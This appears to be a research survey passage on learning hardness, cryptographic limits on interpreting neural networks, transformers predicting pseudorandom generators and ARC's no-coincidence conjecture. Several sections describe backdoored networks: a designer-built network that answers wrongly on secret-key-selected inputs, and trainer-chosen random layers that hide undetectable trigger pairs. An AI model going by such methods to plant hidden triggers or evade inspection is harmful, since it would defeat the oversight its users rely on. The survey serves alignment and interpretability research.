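Here J, which Abbe and Sandon call the "junk flow", is the sum of the step size times the length of the average gradient over a run in which all labels are coin flips. The proof compares this run with one on the real labels. When CP is tiny and the batches are large, the gradients in the two runs differ so little that the noise hides the difference. The two final networks then have nearly the same distribution, and a network trained on coin flips has no information about the target.

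For a fixed problem size, the bound can be weak. With a CP of 7 × 10^-12, its fourth root is about 0.0016, so the bound is informative only if J is less than roughly 300 times σ. The bound becomes strong as n grows. For large enough n, gradient descent with noise of variance at least 2^(-n/10) fails on random parities unless it takes at least 2^(n/10) steps or uses similarly extreme step sizes or gradients. Noise of that variance would be far too small to disrupt Gaussian elimination if it were added to the labels instead.

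The bound rules out nothing when m = 1, as it should, because single-example updates on a specially designed network can carry out Gaussian elimination. For ordinary gradient descent on full averages, Abbe and Sandon find that random parities of k bits are learnable in polynomial time exactly when k stays constant as n grows.

Their earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), includes an experiment with images of 13 × 13 grids in which each square was black with probability 1/2. Each image's label was the parity of its number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned to label its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, a failure that the training loss alone would not show.

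They doubt that ordinary image labels have this problem. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network is likely to correlate slightly with that pixel, which gradient descent can build on. A large parity has no such intermediate steps, because knowing any proper subset of its bits gives no information about the output.

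The experiment used a single fixed function, the parity of all 169 squares, but the bounds above apply to the average over a family of functions. Shoshani and Shamir close much of this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is active. They show that for random weights, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(-|S|/4), where |S| is the number of bits in the parity. Gradient descent with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian starting point therefore behaves almost like a random walk, and the number of steps it needs to make real progress is exponential in |S|. This holds for any fixed parity, including the parity of all the bits.

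Their theorem applies to a loss that rewards correlation with the target. Its constants are useful only for large parities, so it guarantees nothing at |S| = 20. It also does not cover other architectures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a network that processes its input one element at a time, can learn the full parity.

### Small networks that no efficient algorithm can learn

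The limits on gradient descent don't rule out a better algorithm that could learn whatever a small network computes. No efficient algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions, but a network needs several layers to compute one. Other cryptographic assumptions imply that some networks with only one or two hidden layers are also hard to learn.

In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) start from a generator in which each output bit depends on only a few secret bits. There are n secret bits and a public list of n^s random groups of k positions. For each group, the generator applies a fixed rule P to the secret bits in those positions. They assume that for every constant s > 1 there are a constant k and a rule P such that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the output bits from random ones with advantage above 1/3. For example, when n = 1,000 and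 s = 2, the generator produces a million output bits. One candidate rule for s = 2 takes the majority of 73 secret bits and XORs the result with 10 other secret bits.

This becomes a learning problem when each group is an input and the matching output bit is its label. A small network with the secret bits in its weights can compute the label of any group. If a learner could train on some of the groups and predict the labels of the rest, it would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which nobody can predict.

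This makes learning hard for networks of depth 2, meaning one hidden layer and an output unit, if the inputs are independent bits that are 1 with some probability other than one half. For uniformly random bits, the result needs depth 3. If the learner must handle every input distribution, learning is hard at depth 2 even when the number of hidden units grows arbitrarily slowly with n.

Gaussian inputs require another step, because the network has to convert real numbers into bits. A continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the conversion fails for numbers close to zero. Daniely and Vardi add a penalty that forces the network's output to 0 whenever an input contains such a number. Someone with examples of the hard Boolean function can then create Gaussian examples by giving each bit a random magnitude, so a learner for the Gaussian problem would also solve the Boolean one. Gerault and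 colleagues later used a similar device to protect their AES networks from real-valued queries.

Daniely and Vardi's Gaussian result applies to networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves hardness without the output ReLU. The proof assumes the hardness of learning with rounding, a variant of learning with errors in which rounding replaces the random errors. The paper also proves an unconditional hardness result for statistical query algorithms, which receive approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. These algorithms include noisy gradient descent and almost every method with a proven guarantee for learning networks, but not Gaussian elimination or updates based on single examples.

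In a third result, the learner may query the network at any real-valued point. Networks of some constant depth are still hard to learn if either the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption or the learning with errors assumption holds. The proof uses simple pseudorandom functions. Networks with a single hidden layer, however, can be learned efficiently from such queries.

All of these hard networks are carefully constructed, but slightly changing their weights does not always make them easy to learn. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) test this with smoothed analysis in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*. An adversary chooses a network, Gaussian noise perturbs every weight, and the learner must succeed with probability at least 3/4 on the perturbed network. At depth 2 with Gaussian inputs, the noise helps, because an efficient algorithm is known for nearly all perturbed networks.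 The problem stays hard at depth 3, and also at depth 2 if the inputs are biased bits with some noise added.

So hard networks are not isolated points in the space of weights. This does not show that they are typical, because the noise is added to a network that the adversary chose. The table lists the main results.

| Result | Network | Inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Vardi | Depth 2 | Independent biased bits | Local pseudorandom generators |
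| Daniely and Vardi | Depth 3 | Uniform bits or Gaussian | Local pseudorandom generators |
| Chen and colleagues | One hidden layer | Uniform bits | Learning with rounding |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | Learning with rounding; none for statistical query algorithms |
| Chen and colleagues | Constant depth, with queries allowed | Gaussian | Decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors |
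| Daniely and colleagues | Depth 3, noisy weights | Gaussian | Local pseudorandom generators |
| Daniely and colleagues | Depth 2, noisy weights | Biased bits plus noise | Local pseudorandom generators |

If the labels need not come from a network, even a single threshold gate can be hard to fit. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that, if learning with errors is hard, it is also hard to come close to the accuracy of the best gate whose threshold is zero. A function can therefore be hard to find but easy to interpret, since anyone who had that gate's weights could read it easily.

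Natural data is neither Gaussian nor uniform. Many researchers think it lies near a surface of much lower dimension than the number of pixels or other measurements. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that this alone does not make learning easy. A smooth curve is one-dimensional, but it can wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, and the Boolean hardness results then apply. If the surface is small enough for a polynomial number of examples to cover it, learning is easy, because the learner can copy the label of the nearest example. Kiani, Wang and Weber think real data probably lies between these cases. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) cautions that such theorems show only that expressive classes of networks can encode hard prediction problems, not that practical networks are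 unlearnable.

### A conjecture about the loss landscape

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has suggested a geometric explanation for why training does not find pseudorandom functions. The unproven conjecture is that the loss, as a function of the weights, oscillates so much near weights that encode a pseudorandom function that gradient descent gets stuck in local minima or wanders for an exponentially long time, whatever its step size.

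The results above suggest that most of the landscape is different. At any weights chosen without the key, the gradient is nearly the same for every key. Otherwise, a distinguisher could compute the network's derivatives itself and detect their correlation with the unknown function. The landscape may be smooth there without indicating where the solution is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise found that local minima did not seem to cause the failures in their experiments.

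This argument does not apply close to the solution, because the weights there depend on the key. Parities give some reason to doubt that the landscape is always rough near the solution. Shoshani and Shamir point out that the gradient can be fairly large for a hidden unit that gives equal weight to exactly the relevant bits. Also, in a network of constant depth with polynomial width and weights, the loss changes at most polynomially fast as the weights move, so it cannot rise and fall noticeably over exponentially small distances. The conjecture could still hold at larger scales. But the exclusion of PRFs doesn't depend on the conjecture, since the distinguisher argument also covers training methods that use no gradients.

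### What successful generalisation implies

If a network trained on input-output examples predicts fresh examples from the same distribution well, its training run was an efficient learner for that target. It would therefore be a mistake to model the target as a PRF with a random key that the training process never had. The network agrees with the target on most inputs, so on its training distribution it computes something that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

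This makes some worries about interpretability less plausible. If a network's accuracy on new data comes from what it learned from examples, the function behind that accuracy is not an unpredictable cipher. Someone with query access could in principle train a second network to imitate it. Learnable classes are also efficiently defendable against the random-trigger backdoors that Christiano and colleagues studied. However, "learnable" there means that one algorithm can learn every function in the class under every input distribution, and a single successful training run does not establish that.

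The inference is weak for rare inputs. If a network makes no errors on a million fresh examples, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about three in a million. But it could still follow any rule, including one that nobody could learn from examples, on inputs that appear once in a billion examples or that the training distribution never produces. The inference also assumes that the network learned only from examples of a function's inputs and outputs, whereas developers often train on program code, worked solutions and other data that reveals more.

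Learnability doesn't determine whether a network is easy to read, because it is a property of the function, not of the weights that compute it. The network of 21 ReLUs for a 20-bit parity is easy to read, although gradient descent is unlikely to find it. Training can also produce a network that computes a learnable function in a way nobody can follow. A second network trained to imitate that one would predict its outputs but might be just as hard to read.

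## How a trained network could still contain hard-to-read computation

The limits on learning from examples apply to one kind of training, in which a network sees only a function's inputs and outputs and ends up predicting that function well. Hard-to-read computation could still get into a trained network in other ways:

- The training data could show the intermediate steps of a computation, or build up to it through easier tasks.
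- Someone could design the architecture and initial weights so that training carries out a program of their choice.
- The network could do almost anything on inputs unlike its training data.
- Training could store an easily learned function in weights that nobody can follow.
- Random numbers from the initial weights could survive training.

### Teaching the steps

Gradient descent has no practical way to learn the parity of an unknown 20 out of 40 bits from labelled examples alone. The problem becomes much easier if each example also lists the running parity of the subset after every position. Wherever the input bit is 1, the running parity flips if that position is in the subset and stays the same if it isn't. With probability about 99%, a dozen random examples will include at least one 1 at each of the 40 positions, which is enough to recover the whole subset. Each step depends on at most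 two values, the previous parity and the current bit, and gradient descent can learn functions that small.

A curriculum can have a similar effect without showing the network any intermediate steps. The network first learns to output one bit of the subset, then the parity of two bits, then of three. Once it can compute the parity of five, only 35 candidates remain for the sixth bit. The whole curriculum involves about 600 candidates, compared with 1.4 × 10^11 possible subsets.

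In both cases, whoever writes the training data must already know the subset. For a PRF, they must know the key. A developer could train a network on worked AES encryptions under a fixed key, and the network might then compute a function that no efficient learner could have found from inputs and outputs alone. But anyone with this training data could recover the AES-128 key by XORing an input with the result of the first step.

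Real training data mixes steps from many sources, which can remove the advantage of learning from intermediate steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule that generates one bit at a time. Each new bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is at least 0, and the bit generated at step T is the answer. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules from questions and answers alone. Learning is easy given all the intermediate bits from a single source, because each bit gives one linear inequality on the same d weights.

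Now suppose two sources always agree on the answer but reach it by different steps, and the question determines which source responds. MathInstruct, a collection of math problems for training language models, has roughly this form. It combines 13 subsets, some with explanations in words and others with executable programs. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can then be hard again, even if each training example names its source. No efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate that is below one half by any fixed amount. The proof assumes either that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers or that local pseudorandom generators exist. Under the second assumption, T can grow arbitrarily slowly with d.

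Combining the two sources is the hard part. A learner can fit a good predictor to each source, but each predictor is reliable only on the questions its own source would have answered, and the rule that assigns questions to sources may be unlearnable. The learner can still offer both answers, one of which will usually be right. If it is allowed to choose which source to ask about which question, it can avoid the problem, and the number of worked answers it needs from each source does not depend on the target accuracy.

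Step-by-step data can teach a network functions it could not otherwise learn, but the steps need to be fairly uniform, and uniform steps are a readable description of the computation. Anyone with access to the training data can read them. The computation is harder to read when a network has learned from written steps but later performs them internally, and the person examining it has only the weights.

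### Designing a network that runs a program

Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent can solve any learning problem that some efficient algorithm can solve from examples. For each such problem, they construct a polynomial-size network with specific initial weights. Training this network by gradient descent, one example at a time, matches the algorithm's accuracy up to an error that vanishes as the problem grows.

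The network has a memory and a computing part. The memory contains a small group of neurons for every combination of training step, input bit and bit value, so 50 examples of 40 bits require 50 × 40 × 2 = 4,000 groups. At each step, the computing part counts the examples already in memory and activates the groups that match the new one. The gradient update then stores the example by changing the weights in those groups. The neurons in the computing part always operate where their activation function is flat, so their gradients are zero and training doesn't change them. After the last example, the computing part reads the memory and runs the learning algorithm, which for parities could be Gaussian elimination.

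This doesn't make pseudorandom functions learnable, since the network can only match algorithms that exist. But the construction works for any efficient computation on the stored examples, whether or not that computation is meant only to learn the task. A designer could choose a program that learns the task correctly but also uses a secret key to select rare inputs on which to answer wrongly. Gradient descent would then produce a network with a cryptographic trigger, but the network would in effect be deliberately built, because the designer would have written the program into the weights before training began.

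Abbe and Sandon call their settings "in many ways unreasonable". The version that tolerates noise uses a learning rate of about 2 × 10^83. Running the learning algorithm directly would be much more efficient than training a network this way. They sketch how to get the same result with more normal settings, but do not expect anyone to train a network like this in practice.

Most training also averages gradients over batches of examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the effect of averaging depends on the precision of the gradients. If the optimiser rounds gradients to multiples of ρ, a designed network can still imitate any efficient learner with batches smaller than 1/(8ρ). With batches much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the input length, gradient descent is no more powerful than the statistical query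 algorithms described earlier. For ρ = 1/256, imitation is possible with batches of up to 31 examples and becomes impossible in general somewhere above 65,536 × log n. Between these sizes, it is not fully known when imitation is possible.

Proving a limit on gradient descent that doesn't apply to every efficient learner therefore requires assumptions about the training, such as large batches with coarse gradients, or about the network and its initial weights. But these theorems give no reason to think that a network with ordinary random weights contains such a program.

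### Inputs unlike the training data

A language model that is accurate on fresh examples is still untested on nearly all possible inputs. A training set of 10^13 tokens contains at most 10^13 different 100-token passages, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470. Two networks can agree on the entire training set and differ on almost all other inputs.

A network could therefore perform perfectly in training and still run a cipher whenever a prompt begins with some strange string. Training does not rule this out, but that is not evidence that it happens. Abbe and colleagues point out that when a network has many more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and most of them would generalise badly. Gradient descent tends to find settings that generalise well anyway, because it is biased towards some solutions over others. This bias also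 affects what the network does on strange inputs, since the same weights process them.

A cipher would need its own mechanism, and training on ordinary text doesn't reward a network for building a mechanism that such text never uses. The cipher would also have to be exact, since a single wrong gate can ruin its output. Pseudorandom behaviour has to pass every efficient test for randomness, so it is much harder to produce than the erratic behaviour a trained network may well show on strange inputs.

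The argument implies that an accidental cipher is unlikely, but it is not a guarantee. It does not rule out a deliberate cipher, and proving that a network never does something remains hard in the worst case.

### Transformers trained on weak generators

Whether training stores learnable functions in readable weights is partly an empirical question. Random-number generators make a good test, because their outputs look patternless while the rule behind them is short. Most software uses generators that are far weaker than a PRF. One of the simplest is the linear congruential generator, which repeatedly replaces a number x with (ax + c) mod m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives

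1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. The sequence looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. In general, when m is a power of 2 and the sequence visits all m numbers before repeating, the lowest k bits repeat every 2^k steps. A distinguisher needs only the lowest bit.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested the networks on values of a and c that did not appear in training, so the networks had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence. A single layer with one attention head was enough for m = 2,048, and networks with two layers could handle moduli up to 2^32.

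They also worked out most of the network's method. Accuracy jumped whenever the sequence position reached a power of two, which suggested the network was using the repeating low bits. To predict a new number, the network copies the lowest k bits from 2^k steps earlier, for the largest k the sequence so far allows, and then works out the higher bits from several earlier numbers. The main directions in its embedding table sorted numbers by their remainders modulo 2 and modulo 4. The attention head gave the most weight to the numbers 2^k and 2^(k−1) steps back. When the group masked every connection except the strongest, the network could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones.

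In a harder version, the modulus also varied, and the group tested the networks on unseen moduli. This task needed at least three layers. Different heads sorted numbers by their remainders for different primes. When a head that handled the prime 7 was disabled, the network could no longer predict the base-7 digits, while its accuracy on base-2 and base-3 digits fell but stayed above chance. Another head tracked the largest number so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. When the group replaced this head's output with its output on a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024, even though the true modulus was 2,048. However, Tao and colleagues could not determine in detail how the network computes the higher digits when the modulus varies.

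In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) tested permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the software library NumPy. These use the same recurrence internally but shift, XOR, rotate or truncate each number before releasing it. Transformers learned to predict them for moduli up to 2^22, again with unseen values of a and c. Even when a plain linear generator with m = 2^16 released only the top bit of each number, a network predicted the 256th output with 95% accuracy.

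The harder generators required much more data at prediction time. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about √m/2 earlier outputs as input, which is 1,024 for m = 2^22. If the same rule held for NumPy's generator, which has a 128-bit state, a network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs.

Training also became harder. At m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch had only 4% accuracy on the 640th number after 75,000 steps. Starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus removed the long period without progress, and mixing in easier sequences early in training helped further. This curriculum requires only a smaller generator of the same type and, unlike the curriculum for parity, no knowledge of the secret parameters.

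Tao and Barkeshli could explain much less of these networks. The embedding table grouped numbers by how many zeros they contain and how many separate runs the zeros form, which are properties that rotating the bits does not change. The middle layers also separated the types of generator. They leave a full account of the networks' method to future work. The functions these networks compute are learnable, but their weights remain mostly unexplained. No theorem shows that the weights resist interpretation, and a more thorough study might explain them.

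Transformers can implement larger generators. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that there are weights with which a transformer can simulate both the linear congruential generator and the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. The proof does not show that training would find these weights.

None of these generators is cryptographically secure. Training should fail on a secure generator for the same reason it fails on PRFs. The experiments are consistent with this, since the networks succeeded by finding regularities that a secure generator would not have. In the simplest case, researchers could find the same regularities in the weights.

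### Randomness that survives training

Training usually starts from random weights and does not always erase them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, show that the remaining randomness can create a cryptographically hard problem even in an honestly trained network. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of independent Gaussian random numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes this matrix.
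- The later layers roughly preserve distances. If two outputs of the first layer are far apart, the final outputs must also be fairly far apart, and likewise if they are close. The distortion is the ratio between the most and the least that these layers can stretch a distance.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition has some precedent in practice. Engineers sometimes use a fixed random layer to shrink data because it approximately preserves the distances between typical inputs.

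In such a network, some pairs of different inputs have almost equal outputs. For example, let n = 1,000 and m = 50, and let z be a list of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1. Each of the 50 entries of Az is then a Gaussian random number with standard deviation √1,000, or about 32. For any particular z, it is extremely unlikely that all 50 are tiny, but there are 2^1,000 possible lists, enough for some list to shrink every entry by a factor of about 2^(1,000/50) = 2^20, to roughly 3 × 10^-5. Adding this z to an input changes all 1,000 of its numbers but moves the first layer's output by a distance of only about 2 × 10^-4, compared with about 224 for a random z.

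Finding such a list is a different matter. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. If these problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero list of bounded whole numbers that brings every entry of Az below 1/m^ε, for any constant ε > 0. Treating this threshold as roughly 1, the closest pairs in the network are closer than anything an efficient algorithm can find by a factor of about

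2^(n/m)/√(nm) = 2^20/√50,000 ≈ 4,700.

The actual guarantee divides this by the distortion of the later layers. It also omits constants and logarithmic factors, which could matter a lot at this size.

The result holds even for tools that can read every weight, and it doesn't require obfuscation. Suppose an efficient tool could find two inputs with almost equal outputs. Someone trying to solve the hard problem for a given random matrix could use that matrix as the first layer, train the other layers honestly and give the complete network to the tool. Because the later layers roughly preserve distances, the two inputs must already be close after the first layer, so their difference solves the problem. The corresponding argument for PRFs failed because the distinguisher had no weights to give the tool, but here the matrix that defines the hard problem also provides the first layer's weights.

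A trainer who picked z first and then sampled a matrix to fit it would secretly know such a pair. At these sizes, no test of any kind could distinguish that matrix from an honestly sampled one with an advantage above about 0.22, up to logarithmic factors.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the shape of the network. Halving m from 50 to 25 raises the factor from 4,700 to about 7 × 10^9. But the proof uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number, often 0.01. At that value, each layer of leaky ReLUs can add a distortion of 100. With m = 50, one such layer reduces the factor to 47, and a second reduces it below 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

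Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a network of this type on small images of clothing. A linear classifier using its outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the conditions still allow useful learning. But the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which the formula gives about 0.02 even before distortion. The theorem therefore does not guarantee hidden pairs in an honest network of that shape.

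Language models do not meet the conditions either. Their first layer is normally a trained table of embeddings, not a frozen random matrix. Later layers that reduce the number of dimensions also break the second condition, because they can map clearly different vectors to the same vector. An ordinary image classifier has the same problem, so the group trained a network to produce embeddings instead of class labels. They suspect that the result extends to other kinds of compressing matrices but have not proved it.

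The theorem also leaves the network's mechanism readable. Anyone can read the matrix, describe what each layer does and prove by counting that close pairs exist, but no efficient tool can find one. This limits tools that search for inputs a network fails to tell apart, and a failed search is not evidence that no such inputs exist.

### Coherence and cryptographic complexity

A more speculative worry is that training for coherence, which rewards a model for giving answers that fit together across many contexts, drives models towards cryptographic complexity. Keeping more answers consistent might take increasingly intricate computation, until no efficient tool can interpret it. There is no direct evidence for this.

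The argument is weakest where it moves from intricate computation to cryptographically hard computation. A network can be too complicated for people to follow without being hard for every efficient algorithm to analyze. Coherence also seems to work against pseudorandomness. If a model's answers fit together, some of them help to predict others, whereas the past outputs of a pseudorandom function don't help an efficient observer predict the next one. A model could still give coherent answers while computing something pseudorandom internally, but the reward for coherence would not explain why it did.

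Evidence from cryptography also counts against the idea. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, cryptographic functionality nearly always comes from careful design, and minor changes can destroy its security. Most cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups, which is awkward to express in a model that learns from noisy data. The transformers trained on permuted generators had trouble even with generators that were far from secure, and at m = 2^20 they already needed help from an easier task.

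The frozen random layer is an exception because nobody has to design its hardness. But that hardness comes from random numbers that training left unchanged, so it doesn't support the idea that training itself creates such complexity. Better evidence would be that, among models of the same size trained with increasing pressure towards coherence, behaviour became sharply harder to imitate or computations sharply harder to trace as the pressure rose.

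## Whether every surprising behaviour has a short explanation

An explanation can exist even when no efficient tool can find it. Suppose a developer obfuscates a simple circuit and publishes only the result. Together, the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits explain the published circuit, and anyone who has both can check this by running the obfuscator again. Someone who has only the published circuit may have no practical way to recover them. The obfuscation theorems therefore limit the search for explanations, but they leave open whether every surprising behaviour has a short one.

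The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, has based its research programme on the conjecture that every surprising behaviour has a short explanation. It has also tried to make this conjecture precise enough to prove or refute.

### From an intuition about mathematics to a conjecture

Mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, nobody has shown that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but it would be astonishing if 11% of the digits were 3s. Timothy Gowers has suggested that such beliefs rest on the principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

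An explanation of a surprising behaviour need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the main obstacle to proofs about neural networks is that it is hard to prove structure is absent, even where everyone expects it to be. ARC therefore looks for heuristic explanations, which let researchers assume there is no structure until someone points some out.

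Eric Neyman proposed a formal version of Gowers's principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the circuit's output determines its input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The surprising property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

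The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with the property, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V does not accept any π.

The advice string serves as the explanation, and V does not have to find it. For example, the circuit that flips every bit maps any input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n ones, so the property holds. The advice for this circuit only has to be a statement that it consists of 3n parallel NOT gates.

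V must also accept some circuits that lack the property. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is about 1/e, so about 37% of these circuits have the property. For those circuits, there may be nothing to point out except that the first n bits stay the same, so V has to accept that as an explanation, and it will then also accept the 63% that lack the property.

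ARC reached this version after simpler ones failed. The first was about circuits that output 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant function, so this behaviour would not be surprising, and V could do well by ignoring the advice and running the circuit on a few random inputs. The next version was about circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros. V could no longer succeed by sampling inputs, but the tendency of random circuits to be constant was still a problem. Reversible circuits avoid this problem because they can't be constant.

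### Why a random circuit should lack the property

To estimate how rare the property is, we can treat a random reversible circuit as a random permutation of all 3n-bit strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^-n, and these events are nearly independent. The probability that it never happens is therefore about

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n).

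For n = 3, there are 64 inputs that end in 000, and each has a 7/8 probability of giving an output that does not. The probability that all 64 do so is (7/8)^64, or about 0.0002. The approximation e^-8 gives 0.0003, and an exact count for permutations, which never repeat an output, gives 0.0001. For n = 10, the probability is about 10^-445.

A random circuit is treated as a random permutation because cryptographers conjecture that deep enough random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations, which are like pseudorandom functions except that no two inputs share an output. The usual guarantee against polynomial-time tests is not quite enough here, because finding an input that violates the property takes around 2^n attempts. Suppose a test tries 10 × 2^n inputs that end in n zeros. It almost certainly finds a violation in a random permutation, but never finds one in a circuit with the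 property. So if even 1% of random circuits had the property, this test would distinguish them from random permutations with an advantage of about 1%. To rule that out, the circuits must resist tests that run for about 2^n steps, much as the generators in the natural proofs theorem must.

Jacob Hilton of ARC considers the rarity of the property a very weak consequence of the pseudorandomness conjecture, and adds that ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture if the property turned out to be common. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) also point to evidence that does not depend on cryptography, a theorem by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent. If pairs of outputs are close enough to independent, the number of violations has a mean of 2^n and a variance of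 at most about 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about one circuit in 2^n has no violations. This bound is much weaker than e^(-2^n), but at n = 10 it is already below 0.1%.

Pseudorandomness is used here to describe what a circuit without structure looks like, not to hide structure from tools. A circuit with the property then stands out by comparison.

The case for an explanation gets stronger as n grows, because there are too few circuits for any to be likely to have the property by chance. ARC suggests a distribution of circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates. At n = 20, there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits. If each were an independent random permutation, it would have the property with probability about 2^-1,513,000, so we would expect no examples. Yet examples exist, such as the circuit that flips every bit. They must have the property for some reason other than luck,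 and the conjecture is that a short string can always convey that reason.

Neyman reports that ARC generated some small reversible circuits with the property and that the reason was immediately clear from looking at them. This is weak support, since little can be hidden in a small circuit.

### A weaker version of NP = coNP

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. For questions in coNP, every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, because a single input that violates P proves the answer is "no", but a "yes" has no obvious certificate.

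The question is also as hard as any problem in coNP. To show this, Neyman starts with an ordinary Boolean circuit C that takes n bits and returns one bit. The new circuit C′ takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. If C(x) = 1, C′ returns all three unchanged, and if C(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is reversible.

Now set z to all zeros. If some x makes C(x) = 1, then z stays at zero for that x, and the property fails. If no x does, z always becomes all ones, and the property holds. So C′ has the property exactly when C is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in the post has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip. The conclusion is still right, because recognising unsatisfiable circuits is a standard coNP-complete problem.)

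A verifier that never accepted a circuit without the property would therefore imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The conjecture requires much less. The circuits C′ are highly unusual, so V can make mistakes on all of them and still reject 99% of random circuits.

The two statements may be closer than they look. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. Since there are only finitely many circuits of each size, an error rate below the probability of the least likely circuit would mean no errors at all. If the error rate could be pushed that low efficiently enough, it would again follow that NP = coNP.

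The conjecture will be hard to prove or refute. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true as long as the property is rare. Refuting it without unproven assumptions would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. A refutation that relies on cryptographic assumptions seems more realistic. ARC doesn't expect a proof either. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof or refutation.

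### Random neural networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random networks to use in place of the circuits. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and found that this depends on the activation function σ, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. In wide, deep networks with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has a mean of zero on a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting that mean from ReLU makes it meet the condition.

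The proof tracks, layer by layer, the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs. The correlation at each layer is a fixed function of the correlation at the previous one. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same response to every input. With the shifted ReLU, 0.5 falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and it approaches 0. The correlation can approach 0 only if the activations have zero mean. Otherwise, even uncorrelated signals become correlated at the next layer, because each activation contains the same constant part.

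These figures are for infinitely wide networks. At finite width, some dependence remains and shrinks only polynomially as the width grows. For random reversible circuits of polynomial size, the remaining dependence is exponentially small.

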